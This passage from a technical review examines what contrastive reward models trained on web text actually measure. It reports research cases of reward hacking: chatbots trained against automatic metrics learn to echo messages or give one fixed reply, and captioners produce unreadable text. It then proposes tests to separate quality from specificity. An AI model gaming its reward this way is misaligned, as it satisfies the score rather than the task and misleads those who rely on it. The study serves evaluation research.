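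None of the replies printed in the paper copies the whole message. The researchers tuned the weights to maximise BLEU, which kept the replies close to human ones. For reranking, this tends to give the two networks roughly equal weight, which corresponds to a λ of about 1, a much stronger penalty than 0.1 if the score is in nats.

### The same score as a training reward

*DialoGPT* is the clearest test of what happens as optimisation pressure increases, because its developers used the same score to select replies and to train the model. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2019) built the chatbot from GPT-2 and 147 million Reddit exchanges. They scored each reply by p(x|y), the probability a second model assigns to the original message given the reply. For a fixed message, p(x) is constant, so this score rises with the PMI, which equals log p(x|y) − log p(x).

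For selection, they sampled 16 replies and kept the one with the highest score. Compared with greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next word, this raised the share of distinct word pairs from 26% to 46% and the average reply length from 12 to 17 words, while human replies averaged 13. Random sampling accounts for some of the added variety. BLEU fell slightly, from 4.6% to 3.9%. Judges sometimes preferred the selected replies to human ones, perhaps because many of the human replies were erratic or referred to memes the judges didn't know.

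Reinforcement learning on the same score steadily raised the reward, but the policy easily collapsed into repeating the message. This failure had been predicted, and it did not show in the reward.

Earlier work had used similar rewards with recurrent networks. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation* (2016) used a mutual-information score as its reward, and *Generating Informative and Diverse Conversational Responses via Adversarial Information Maximization* (2018) maximised a lower bound on the mutual information. Zhang, Sun and colleagues followed the 2018 method and noted that recurrent networks had not collapsed so easily. They suspect that transformers get trapped in local optima because they are more powerful. A simpler explanation is that copying is nearly the best a policy can do under this reward, and transformers are better at copying. Zhang, Sun and colleagues left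 regularised training for later work, so their experiment doesn't show whether a KL penalty would have helped.

### Training against automatic dialogue metrics

In *Probing the Robustness of Trained Metrics for Conversational Dialogue Systems*, Deriu, Tuggener and colleagues (2022) looked for this kind of failure. They took automatic metrics that rate a reply without a reference answer and trained the chatbot Blenderbot to maximise each one. Each run lasted 7,500 updates, and their published training algorithm has no KL penalty. They repeated every run ten times and examined the one with the highest reward.

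The policies learned three strategies: copying the conversation, giving one fixed reply to everything, and filling a fixed template with words from the conversation. The table gives the average scores on DailyDialog, a set of everyday conversations.

| Metric | Human reply | Copied conversation | Trained policy | Policy's strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USR, retrieval score | 0.928 | 0.998 | 0.998 | Copying |
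| USR, masked-word score | 0.409 | 0.811 | 0.505 | Fixed reply |
| MAUDE | 0.898 | 0.921 | 0.985 | Fixed reply |
| Blender language model | 0.183 | 0.233 | 0.239 | Fixed reply |
| ATT | 0.0006 | 0.0002 | 0.435 | Fixed reply |

The USR retrieval score comes from a model that learned to recognise the true reply to a conversation, so it is the closest of these metrics to an in-batch reward model. Copies got almost the maximum score, and training on it led to copying on two of the three datasets. The Blender score comes from a language model and measures something like predictability. The policy trained on it settled on a polite stock reply asking what the other person does for a living. A copy scored almost as high as that reply, as it did in the calculation for log p(y|x).

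A policy doesn't always find the best exploit. Under the masked-word score, copying would have earned 0.811, but the policy settled on a fixed reply that scored 0.505. A fixed reply is probably easier to find, since training can reinforce the same words after every prompt.

Some of the fixed replies don't fit the theory. A reply's density ratio averages 1 over all prompts, so an ideal classifier trained on equal numbers of true and random pairs would give any fixed reply an average score of at most 0.5. On PersonaChat, a dataset of conversations between strangers, the USR retrieval score gave a fixed reply about loving music an average of 0.977, compared with 0.927 for human replies. The excess over 0.5 comes from an error in the trained scorer, not from the PMI. A policy can therefore gain a great deal from the scorer's errors, and the formula can't predict what those errors will be.

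Deriu and colleagues chose metrics that correlate well with human judgments, such as USR, whose correlation is about 0.4. A metric can rank ordinary replies reasonably well and still give its highest scores to terrible ones.

### Echoes without any training of the policy

Some chatbots choose their replies from a stored list by score, so if they repeat the user's message, the scoring must be the cause. In *Avoiding Echo-Responses in a Retrieval-Based Conversation System*, Fedorenko, Smetanin and Rodichev (2017) trained a scorer on 79 million tweets and their replies, using replies to other tweets as negatives. They tested it on 509 short exchanges, with every message and reply among the candidates. For the input "What is the purpose of dying?", the scorer ranked the same question first.

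They then tried harder negatives, meaning candidates the model scored almost as high as the true reply. Position 0 is the top of the list, and a negative difference means the message scored higher than its own reply.

| Negatives | Average position of the message | Reply's score minus message's | True reply in the top two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random replies | 0.9 | −0.15 | 18% |
| Hard replies | 0.49 | −0.25 | 23% |
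| Hard replies and messages | 19.43 | −0.09 | 29% |

Using harder negative replies made the system better at finding the true reply but slightly worse at avoiding echoes. This matters for web text, where the hard negatives are other passages from the same page. These don't repeat the prefix, so rejecting them doesn't train the model to score a copy lower.

Adding the messages themselves as negatives largely solved the problem, although a message still outscored its true reply on average. Deleting exact copies from the list also worked fairly well and required no retraining. It put the true reply in the top two 26% of the time. Some echoes are good replies, such as "Hello" in answer to "Hello", so a developer wouldn't want to remove all of them.

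The density ratio explains why this kind of negative helps. Suppose a developer adds a copy of each prefix to that prefix's 31 in-batch negatives, making one negative in 32 a copy. In the earlier example, a copy had a probability of 3 in 10 million among the positives, so its ideal score would fall from 285 nats to log(0.0000003 × 32), or about −11.5. The developer would also have to match the lengths, because Fan and colleagues' prefixes are half as long as their continuations and the model could otherwise learn to reject copies by length alone.

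Echoing is one form of a wider preference for matching words. *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (2025) reports that search models such as Contriever favour documents that are short, mention the relevant words early or repeat the query's wording, and that these preferences can outweigh whether a document contains the answer. Favouring repeated wording is consistent with the PMI, but favouring short documents isn't, because additional relevant detail should raise the PMI or leave it unchanged. These models compress a whole document into one list of numbers, so extra text may weaken the match with the query.

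Better negatives are a common remedy here too. According to *Saving Dense Retriever from Shortcut Dependency in Conversational Search* (2022), in-batch negatives are often so easy to reject that a model learns shortcuts. The paper's remedy is to add negative passages that a keyword search or the retriever itself ranks highly.

### Finer detail and broken grammar in captions

An image captioner can't copy its input, so it is a better test of the other predictions. *Fine-grained Image Captioning with CLIP Reward* (2022) describes a captioner that imitated human captions for 15 epochs, then trained for 25 more with CLIP's matching score as the reward. CLIP learned from matched and mismatched image-text pairs from the web, much as a reward model learns from in-batch negatives.

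In the table, "image found" is how often a search model finds the right image from the caption alone. CIDEr measures similarity to human captions, and the last column is the percentage of background details from human notes that the captions mention.

| Captions | Image found | CIDEr | Background details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 29.5% | – | – |
| Imitation only | 21.8% | 110.3 | 11.6% |
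| CLIP reward | 42.5% | 11.2 | 20.8% |
| CLIP reward plus grammar score | 35.8% | 71.0 | 21.8% |

The captions became more specific than human ones, as expected from the PMI, although the search model was also a version of CLIP and so shared some of the reward's biases. But they became much harder to read. One caption about parked planes ended with "outside a terminal window motion position area motionn".

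Nearly all captions in CLIP's training data are readable, so readability cancels out of the density ratio and the score doesn't reward it. The training method also had no KL penalty to keep the captioner close to normal English. The researchers repaired much of the damage by adding a second score, trained to separate real captions from copies with repeated, missing or shuffled words. Annotators then preferred the resulting captions to those from a captioner trained on CIDEr by 51% to 31%, and the rest were ties.

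These results don't test the prediction about false details, because the measure of background detail counts what a caption gets right but has no penalty for mentioning objects that aren't in the image.

### Collapse and strange wording in stories

*Robust Preference Learning for Storytelling via Contrastive Reinforcement Learning* (Castricato, Havrilla et al., 2022) used a score from CARP to train a version of GPT-2. CARP had learned to match story passages with the critiques people wrote about them, using critiques of other stories as negatives. The score measures how well a story fits a given criterion, such as vivid imagery.

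Training on this score was unreliable. In some early runs the policy exploited the score and collapsed, even though the reward included a KL penalty for moving away from the original model. In others it learned nothing. Castricato and colleagues attributed some of these failures to CARP giving too many middling scores. They sorted the critiques into groups and retrained the scorer to recognise a few distinct categories.

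They then asked 25 people to read short passages and pick the criterion that each one was meant to satisfy.

| Method | Correct topic, of six | Correct moral character, of three |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX, 20 billion parameters, with a prompt | 48.9% | 46.0% |
| GPT-2 with the original CARP score | 53.3% | 50.6% |
| GPT-2 with the retrained score | 61.5% | 67.5% |

A policy outperformed a prompted model more than 20 times its size. But the test measured whether readers could recognise the criterion, which is close to measuring specificity. It did not measure whether they liked the story.

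A sample written for "imagery" suggests that a passage can be specific to its prompt without being good writing. It describes a creature with a "palpifer-like body" and a "damnable criseness", and it is clearly not about family or music. The prediction was that a policy would favour rare words that fit the prompt, but here it seems to have gone further and made up words. This is only one sample, so it's weak evidence.

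### Copying under a reward from human labels

Rewards trained on human labels can also cause copying, so copying doesn't prove that a score measures PMI. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, OpenAI researchers trained a summariser with 60,000 human comparisons. It copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles, despite a KL penalty (λ = 0.03 for Reddit and 0.1 for news).

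The researchers give two explanations for the copying. Copying is an easy way to be accurate, and they had told the labellers to penalise inaccuracy but not copying. When they checked 30 summaries from each dataset, 26 and 29 were accurate, compared with 6 from each before training. The labellers may also have used copying as a quick test of accuracy. They preferred the summariser's output to human-written summaries 96% of the time on Reddit posts and 84% on news, and they liked the first three sentences of the source even more.

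The summariser copied selectively. Its summaries of news articles began with the article's first three words 78% of the time, but only 1.4% of the time when the article opened with a label such as "Winner:". For Reddit posts that began with a greeting like "hi", the figure was 0.2%. Good judgement could explain skipping a greeting, but so could a score for specificity, since a greeting gives little information about which post it came from. The model had also skipped these openings before training, so the reward may not be the cause.

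The starting policy had a large effect on copying. When the researchers first trained the model to imitate human summaries and then applied reinforcement learning, it copied whole sentences only 6% of the time on Reddit posts and 30% on news. Fan and colleagues started from instruction-tuned models that could already answer mathematics problems, which should similarly make copying less likely.

### Reward models trained on continuations

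The closest precedent in design is *RankGen* (2022), a model that reranks generated text. Its developers used the true continuation of each prefix as the positive and other continuations in the batch as negatives. For some prefixes, they also used a continuation written by a language model as a negative. Its score should reward both fit to the prefix and signs of human authorship, by the density-ratio argument. Its training continuations vary from 10 to 128 words so that it can compare candidates of different lengths. Fan and colleagues train on fixed lengths, which doesn't prepare a model for such comparisons.

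Fan and colleagues provide the only direct evidence of what happens to their kind of reward model as selection gets stronger. With the 8-billion-parameter Llama policy on GSM8K, the centred model's accuracy rose with N and then levelled off, whereas the uncentred model's accuracy peaked early and then fell below that of random choice.

A reward model does worse than random only if the answers it scores highest are worse than average. A few outliers are enough to cause this. Suppose 1% of answers are wrong and get extremely high scores. Best-of-2 then picks one of them on 2% of problems, but best-of-32 picks one on 28%. Even if the model ranked all other answers perfectly, accuracy at N = 32 couldn't exceed 72%, on a benchmark where this policy normally gets more than 80% right. Fan and colleagues likewise suspect that the uncentred model produces spurious high scores and that centring suppresses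 them. They don't print the chosen answers, so it's unclear whether the outliers were echoes, unfinished solutions or something else.

Results on RewardBench 2, the preference benchmark, showed little sign of the problem. The uncentred model's best gains were slightly higher than the centred model's on mathematics (16.9 points against 16.4), safety and the other subsets, though its best average gain was lower (6.4 against 7.7). A benchmark with four responses per prompt rarely includes the kind of outlier that appears among 32 samples.

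Choosing by a score can also do worse than choosing at random with fewer candidates, if the score is applied to data unlike its training data. Li and colleagues used a head trained on edited captions to choose among 12 generated images for each of 160 difficult prompts. Its choices passed an automatic check 6.5 percentage points less often than random ones (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 11.6). When the head was instead trained on the image generator's own verified successes and failures, its choices passed 5.4 percentage points more often than random ones.

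Best-of-32 applies fairly mild optimisation pressure. Best-of-N moves a policy at most log N − (N − 1)/N nats from its starting distribution, which is 2.5 nats for N = 32. The OpenAI researchers let two of their writing-style policies move 6 and 10 nats. So the centred model's stable curve doesn't show that its score would hold up under reinforcement learning.

In the GRPO experiments, Fan and colleagues report only accuracy, which went up. Their policies can't have replaced most answers with copies of the question, since a copy would count as wrong. But a policy could have restated more and more of the question before solving it, which would lower accuracy only if the answers ran past the 512-token limit. The results also come from each run's best epoch, so they wouldn't show a later decline.

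Full copying is probably less of a risk for mathematics answers than it was for the dialogue systems. Dialogue messages were often a single short sentence, which a chatbot might repeat by chance, whereas a policy would hardly ever write out a whole mathematics problem unprompted. Fan and colleagues' reward model also processes the prompt and response together, whereas Fedorenko and colleagues' scorer encoded them separately and compared the results, which almost guarantees that similar texts score highly. Partial echoing and finer but unhelpful detail are more plausible in mathematics answers, but none of the published results cover them.

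The most recent experiment on training a policy with a label-free score found little effect from the score itself. Li and colleagues used direct preference optimisation, which trains a policy on pairs of better and worse responses without a separate reinforcement-learning stage. Before training, 44.6% of the policy's captions mentioned an object that wasn't in the image. This fell to 39.0% when their trained head chose the pairs and to 41.2% when they chose the pairs at random.

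## Tests that would tell the readings apart

Most published results on web-text reward models fit more than one reading. Better accuracy on GSM8K, for example, could come from a score that tracks quality, one that matches the reliability of the prompt, or one that favours the policy's most common answer. A more useful test scores responses for which the readings predict different scores. The table lists eight tests and the result each reading predicts. The last column covers the view that the score measures whatever separates the positives from the negatives.

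| Test | Quality | Specificity | Predictability | Artefact of the negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right and wrong answers on one topic | Right answer scores higher | About equal | More common answer scores higher | About equal, unless the negatives included wrong answers |
| Copy or paraphrase of the prompt | Both low | Both very high | Copy high, paraphrase much lower | High, unless the negatives included copies |
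| Added rare detail | True detail helps, false one hurts, unrelated one hurts a little | True and false help equally, unrelated does nothing | All three lower the score | Helps if such details are more common among positives |
| Correct answer after a careless prefix | Still beats the wrong answer | Lead shrinks or reverses | Loses only if most careless writers get it wrong | No lead if the negatives came from the same page |
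| Same response, swapped prompt | Falls if the response no longer answers the prompt | Falls sharply, so a generic response beats it | Falls, but stock phrases stay high | Falls if the negatives answered other prompts |
| Regression on log p(y\|x) and log p(y) | Correctness matters with both held fixed | Equal and opposite coefficients | Only log p(y\|x) matters | log q(y\|x) fits better than log p(y) |
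| Retraining with other negatives | Same ranking | Same ranking | Same ranking | Ranking changes as the density ratio predicts |
| Rising optimisation pressure | More correct answers | Echoes and prompt-specific details | Stock phrases and repetition | More of whatever marks the positives |

For reward models trained on web text, there seem to be no published results for the copy, added-detail, careless-prefix, swapped-prompt or regression tests. The other three tests have partial results. RewardBench 2 compares right and wrong answers to mathematics problems, but doesn't match them for predictability. Fan and colleagues varied the batch size and the way they split passages, which changed the negatives along with other things. Their best-of-N curves show how accuracy changes as N increases, but not what the chosen answers looked like. An outside researcher may also have to train a model first,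 because the project's Hugging Face page, *reward-scaling*, listed the two training sets but no models in March 2026.

Because of the free offset, every test should compare responses to the same prompt. The responses should also have the same length. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* treats length as an unavoidable bias in preference data, since people tend to prefer fuller answers, and training on continuations of a single length leaves the effect of length on the reward undetermined. Running each test on an untrained head and on the backbone's log-likelihood would show what the contrastive training added.

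### Planted errors and harmless edits

The most informative results so far come from captions. Li and colleagues took pools of 16 captions that a policy had written for the same image and added faulty copies. A language model wrote an average of 3.4 copies per pool, each with one error, and templates supplied four more. Every scorer ranked the original above its own faulty copy at least 93% of the time. A scorer that checked only the topic would have done so about 50% of the time, so these scorers measure more than topic.

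However, it doesn't show that the scorers detected the errors, because the faulty copies had been edited, and an edit can make a sentence less natural even when the sentence stays true. Li and colleagues therefore also made edits that kept the captions true.

| Scorer | Prefers original to false edit | Prefers original to true edit |
|---|---|---|
| 2B head | At least 93% | 51% |
| 8B head | At least 93% | 29% |
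| Log-likelihood judge | At least 93% | 91% |

The log-likelihood judge scored the original higher almost as often for true edits as for false ones, so its success on false edits is poor evidence that it detects errors. The trained heads behaved very differently on true edits, so they do not simply measure predictability.

The 2B head scored false edits lower than the originals and favored neither of two true versions, as a quality score should. The 8B head scored the edited version higher 71% of the time, so something other than truth must have raised those scores. Length is a possible cause if the edits made captions slightly longer, because this head tends to score longer responses higher.

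Detecting planted errors still didn't help the heads choose better captions. The gap between an original and its faulty copy was only 0.3 to 1.1 times the standard deviation of the scores within a pool. A rough calculation shows why this is too small. Suppose two different captions of the same image vary as much as captions in the pool usually do, and one of them has an extra error. If the scores are roughly normal and the error costs m standard deviations, the better caption wins with probability

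$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This gives 58% for m = 0.3 and 78% for m = 1.1. An original and its copy share nearly all their wording, so even a small penalty decides between them, but between two independently written captions other differences often outweigh it. The policy's real errors may also be harder to detect than planted ones.

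A planted-error test on text should report both accuracy and the size of the margin, and separate the results by type of error. In Li and colleagues' image experiments, a 2B head recognised a swapped object 94% of the time but a wrong colour or count only 71% of the time. In mathematics, answering about the wrong shape might correspond to the swapped object, and subtracting the wrong number to the wrong colour or count.

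Unlike web-text reward models, these heads were also trained largely to reject edited captions, so the 93% is very weak evidence of how Fan and colleagues' models would do.

### Swapping the prompt

Reward models trained on human preferences can do badly at matching responses to prompts. In *The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)Consistency on RLHF*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2024) built a test called Contrast Instructions from pairs of similar prompts that need different answers, such as questions about what "RAM" and "ROM" stand for. They kept pairs whose sentence embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning) had a cosine similarity between 0.75 and 0.9.

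The test uses pairs of prompts, each with its own response. *Response consistency* is how often the reward model, given one prompt, scores that prompt's response above the other prompt's. *Instruction consistency* is how often it scores a response higher with its own prompt than with the other one. The table shows averages over four datasets covering question answering, translation, summarisation and paraphrasing.

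| | Response consistency | Instruction consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| 7B reward models trained on preferences | 53.6 | 49.4 |
| People | 82.8 | 81.7 |

The human figures come from majority votes by three of the researchers on 100 examples, so they are only estimates, but the gap is very large.

Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, explain how this can happen. In preference data, each pair of responses usually appears with only one prompt, so a reward model can lower its loss by learning which response looks better regardless of the prompt. When they replaced each prompt given to QRM-Llama3-8B with others from the same dataset, the score gap between the two responses stayed centred on its original value.

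Mao and colleagues split the gap between responses a and b into a part that depends on the prompt and a *prompt-free* part, g(a, b). They choose g so that, once it has been subtracted, the model has no average preference between the two responses:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\sigma\big(s(x,a)-s(x,b)-g(a,b)\big)\Big]=\tfrac12.$$

The average gives more weight to prompts likely to produce both responses. The left-hand side falls steadily as g rises, so a binary search finds g without a second model. They then used g during training, giving priority to pairs with a small prompt-free gap. This raised the average RewardBench accuracy of a reward model built on Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 72% to 82%. They acknowledge that a reward may not be the sum of two parts, so the values of g are approximate.

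They also built a dataset to expose the problem. They copied preference pairs, reversed the labels, and added a request to each copied prompt for the longest or shortest possible response, whichever made the reversed label correct. A model that used the prompts could have learned both the original and the reversed preferences. With ordinary training, the model learned mainly about length, and its average accuracy on RewardBench was 46.4%, compared with 52.0% after training on the original data alone. Giving priority to pairs whose two responses had similar prompt-free rewards raised accuracy to 51.6%.

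A reward model trained on continuations should have the opposite weakness, since learning that a text is good in general doesn't lower its loss. The ideal score shows what remains when we average over randomly chosen prompts:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p(x)}\left[\log\frac{p(y\mid x)}{p(y)}\right]=-\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x\mid y)\big)\le 0.$$

This average is highest, at zero, for a response that is equally likely after every prompt, and falls as the response becomes more specific. In the earlier two-prompt corpus, response 1 scores 0.47 nats higher than the stock phrase after prompt 1 but 0.92 nats lower after prompt 2. Swapping the prompt therefore reverses the preference, whereas it hardly changed the gap in QRM-Llama3-8B.

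A preference-trained model may give a well-written answer a high score even if it answers a different question. A continuation-trained model should score the mismatched answer lower, but may score good and bad answers to the right question about the same. It should therefore do especially well on Contrast Instructions. Failing that test would suggest that it had learned to match only broad topics, which is possible because random web pages seldom differ as subtly as questions about RAM and ROM. Passing wouldn't establish that it measures specificity rather than quality, since an answer about RAM is also a wrong answer to a question about ROM.

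The measure of instruction consistency needs changing for these models, because it compares scores across prompts and so includes the free offset. For prompts A and B with responses a and b, a better measure is

$$\big[s(A,a)-s(A,b)\big]-\big[s(B,a)-s(B,b)\big].$$

The offsets cancel, and so does any part of the score that depends only on the response. That includes log p(y), so PMI and log p(y|x) give exactly the same value. This measure can show that a reward model uses the prompt, but it can't distinguish specificity from predictability.

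The result also depends on how the replacement prompts are weighted. In the two-prompt corpus, response 1 trails the stock phrase by 0.22 nats when both prompts are weighted equally. Mao and colleagues' method gives prompt 1 four times the weight of prompt 2, because prompt 1 is more likely to produce both responses, and response 1 then has a prompt-free lead of 0.21 nats. Equal weights are better for testing a model trained on in-batch negatives, because its negatives also come from randomly chosen prompts.

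### Copies, details and base rates

In the copy test, a researcher would take a few hundred prompts and, for each one, score an ordinary correct answer, an exact copy of the prompt, a paraphrase of it and a copy of a different prompt, all cut to the same length. The copy of a different prompt shows whether the model gives high scores to any text that reads like a question. The paraphrase helps separate specificity from predictability because it identifies the prompt almost as well as a copy does, but its exact wording is much less likely.

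A high score for copies would be strong evidence against the quality reading. A low score would be weaker evidence against the specificity reading, because the training data contains almost no copies.

One could test how added details affect the reward by inserting one of four sentences into the same correct answer. For the room problem, the sentence could give the true diagonal of the floor, give a false diagonal, mention an unrelated fact, or be neutral filler. Comparing the first three versions with the filler version controls for the extra length and the interruption. The false diagonal must be as plausible as the true one, because otherwise an apparent preference for truth could be a preference for the more familiar number.

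A regression can separate specificity from predictability more directly. For each prompt xᵢ and several responses y, it fits

$$s(x_i,y)=\alpha_i+a\,\log p(y\mid x_i)+b\,\log p(y)+c\,\text{correct}(x_i,y)+\varepsilon.$$

The constant αᵢ absorbs the offset for each prompt. If the score measures PMI, b equals −a and c is zero. If it measures predictability, only a is nonzero. If it measures quality, c is positive even after accounting for both probabilities. The centring penalty shrinks all the scores, so the ratio of b to a is more informative than the absolute size of either coefficient.

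The candidates should include short answers, stock phrases and admissions of ignorance as well as worked solutions, because solutions to the same problem vary too little in PMI for the regression to separate the two terms.

Estimating p(y) is the hard part. Woodrow and Piech found that base rates were the main bottleneck on two of their three datasets, even though they could check those rates against human answers. For a long response, averaging the backbone's probabilities over a sample of other prompts will usually underestimate p(y), because a specific response gets most of its overall probability from a few closely related prompts, which the sample will probably miss.

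Errors of this kind can make a PMI score look like a mixture of PMI and predictability. Suppose the true log p(y|x) and log p(y) have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, and the estimate of log p(y) contains independent noise with the same variance. For an exact PMI score, the regression would then give coefficients of about 0.71 and −0.43 instead of 1 and −1. A researcher could check for this by first running the regression on artificial text with known probabilities.

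### Retraining and rising pressure

To test whether the negatives determine what the score measures, researchers could train several models on the same positives but different negatives, such as shuffled web pages, neighbouring passages from the same page, and faulty copies of the true continuation. All the models would then rank the same answers. Comparing their accuracy wouldn't be enough, since two of Li and colleagues' heads tied on a benchmark while measuring different things. A better comparison is how often two models pick different best answers, and whether this happens more often when their negatives differ than when only their random seeds do.

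Overlap between training and test data could distort the comparison. Li and colleagues found that 326 of the 1,247 pairs in VL-RewardBench overlapped with the RLAIF-V training set. Models with all their weights trained on RLAIF-V scored 80% on those pairs, while models that had never seen them scored 60% to 64%. The RLAIF-V models had no lead on the remaining pairs. FineMath consists of public web pages, so it could easily contain well-known test problems.

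The last test is to read the outputs as selection gets stronger. A researcher could sample 1,024 answers per problem and choose the best of 1, 4, 16, 64, 256 and 1,024, recording accuracy at each step along with measurements such as the share of the prompt that the answer repeats, the number of true and false details, and how often the answer is unfinished. The log-likelihood judge should choose from the same candidates, since a trait that increases under both scores can't separate specificity from predictability. Best-of-1,024 moves the policy by at most 5.9 nats, compared with 2.5 for the 32 samples in Fan and colleagues' experiments.

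The reward model's internal states may help in choosing which responses to read, since nobody can read them all. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) used GPT-4 to identify responses that had exploited a preference-trained reward model. In that model's internal representation, these responses formed a separate group far from the ordinary ones, as measured by Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how much normal responses vary in each direction. A distant response may just be unusual, so this method is better for choosing responses to inspect than for deciding which reading is right.

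### A worked test on mathematics problems

One test would present a web-text reward model with a combination of right and wrong answers, planted errors and careless prefixes. The word problems would be newly written to avoid any that appear in FineMath. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct would attempt them until 400 problems had a correct solution and another 400 had an incorrect one.

For each correct solution, the researcher changes one step and carries the mistake through to the final answer. In the room problem, the edited solution might subtract 2,204 instead of 2,304 and reach a height of 18.9 feet. For each incorrect solution, the researcher fixes the first mistake and carries the correction through. Each problem now has a right and a wrong solution with nearly the same wording and length. The right solution is the original in half the pairs and the edited copy in the other half, so a reward model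 can't appear to recognise errors just by scoring edited text lower.

Each problem also gets a solution that would be correct if the problem had different numbers, such as a floor of 20 by 40 feet. Under every reading, this solution should score lower than the correct one. If it doesn't, the reward model probably isn't using the numbers in the problem, and the other comparisons mean little.

The reward model scores each solution twice, once after a careful prefix and once after a careless one. Each prefix is 512 tokens long, as in training, and contains worked examples of other problems followed by the same new problem. The careful examples are tidy and correct, while the careless ones contain spelling mistakes and wrong sums. Because these mistakes are in other problems, a continuation doesn't have to build on them. Each model gives 800 × 3 × 2 = 4,800 scores.

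| Reading | Error planted in a right solution | Error fixed in a wrong solution | Effect of the careless prefix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | Right solution wins | Right solution wins | None |
| Specificity to the problem only | No preference | No preference | None |
| Specificity, including the writer's reliability | Right solution wins after a careful prefix | Right solution wins after a careful prefix | Preference shrinks or reverses |
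| Predictability | Right solution wins | Wrong solution usually wins | Smaller preference for right solutions |

The predictability row is based on the assumption that the original wording is usually more probable, as it was for captions. Comparing the backbone's log-likelihoods for the two texts in each pair would show whether this is also true for mathematics.

The main analysis uses only the pairs in which the log-likelihood judge prefers the wrong solution after the careful prefix. If the judge prefers originals about as often as it did for captions, about 390 pairs will qualify. The reward model's accuracy on these pairs would then have a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points and a 95% confidence interval of about 5 points either way.

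If the right solution scores higher in clearly more than 55% of these pairs, neither predictability nor specificity to the problem alone can explain the result. The careless prefix then separates quality from reliability matching, because the right solution should still score higher after that prefix only if the score measures quality. If the right solution scores higher in less than 45% of pairs, predictability is the best explanation. A result close to 50% would fit specificity to the problem, provided the model gives lower scores to solutions with the wrong numbers.

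The result may well be mixed. Suppose the right solution wins 70% of the pairs with a planted error and 40% of the pairs with a corrected one. The average of 55% suggests a small preference for correct solutions, while half the difference, 15 points, suggests a larger preference for original wording. With 800 pairs, each estimate has a standard error of about 1.8 points.

The test would have two controls, the same network before its contrastive training and one of the Skywork models. An untrained head can prefer correct solutions by luck, so the change during training matters more than the final accuracy. If the Skywork model also fails to recognise the correct solutions, the errors are probably too subtle for the test to be useful. Repeating everything with the same neutral text added after each solution, to bring the responses up to 1,024 tokens, would show whether the result depends on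 the unfamiliar length of the original responses.

The same problems can also test the effect of the negatives. A second model trained on the same web pages, but with faulty copies of the continuations among its negatives, should learn to prefer original wording. It would then score the right solution higher in more of the pairs with a planted error and in fewer of the pairs with a corrected error, unless it had learned something about mathematics that applies to both.
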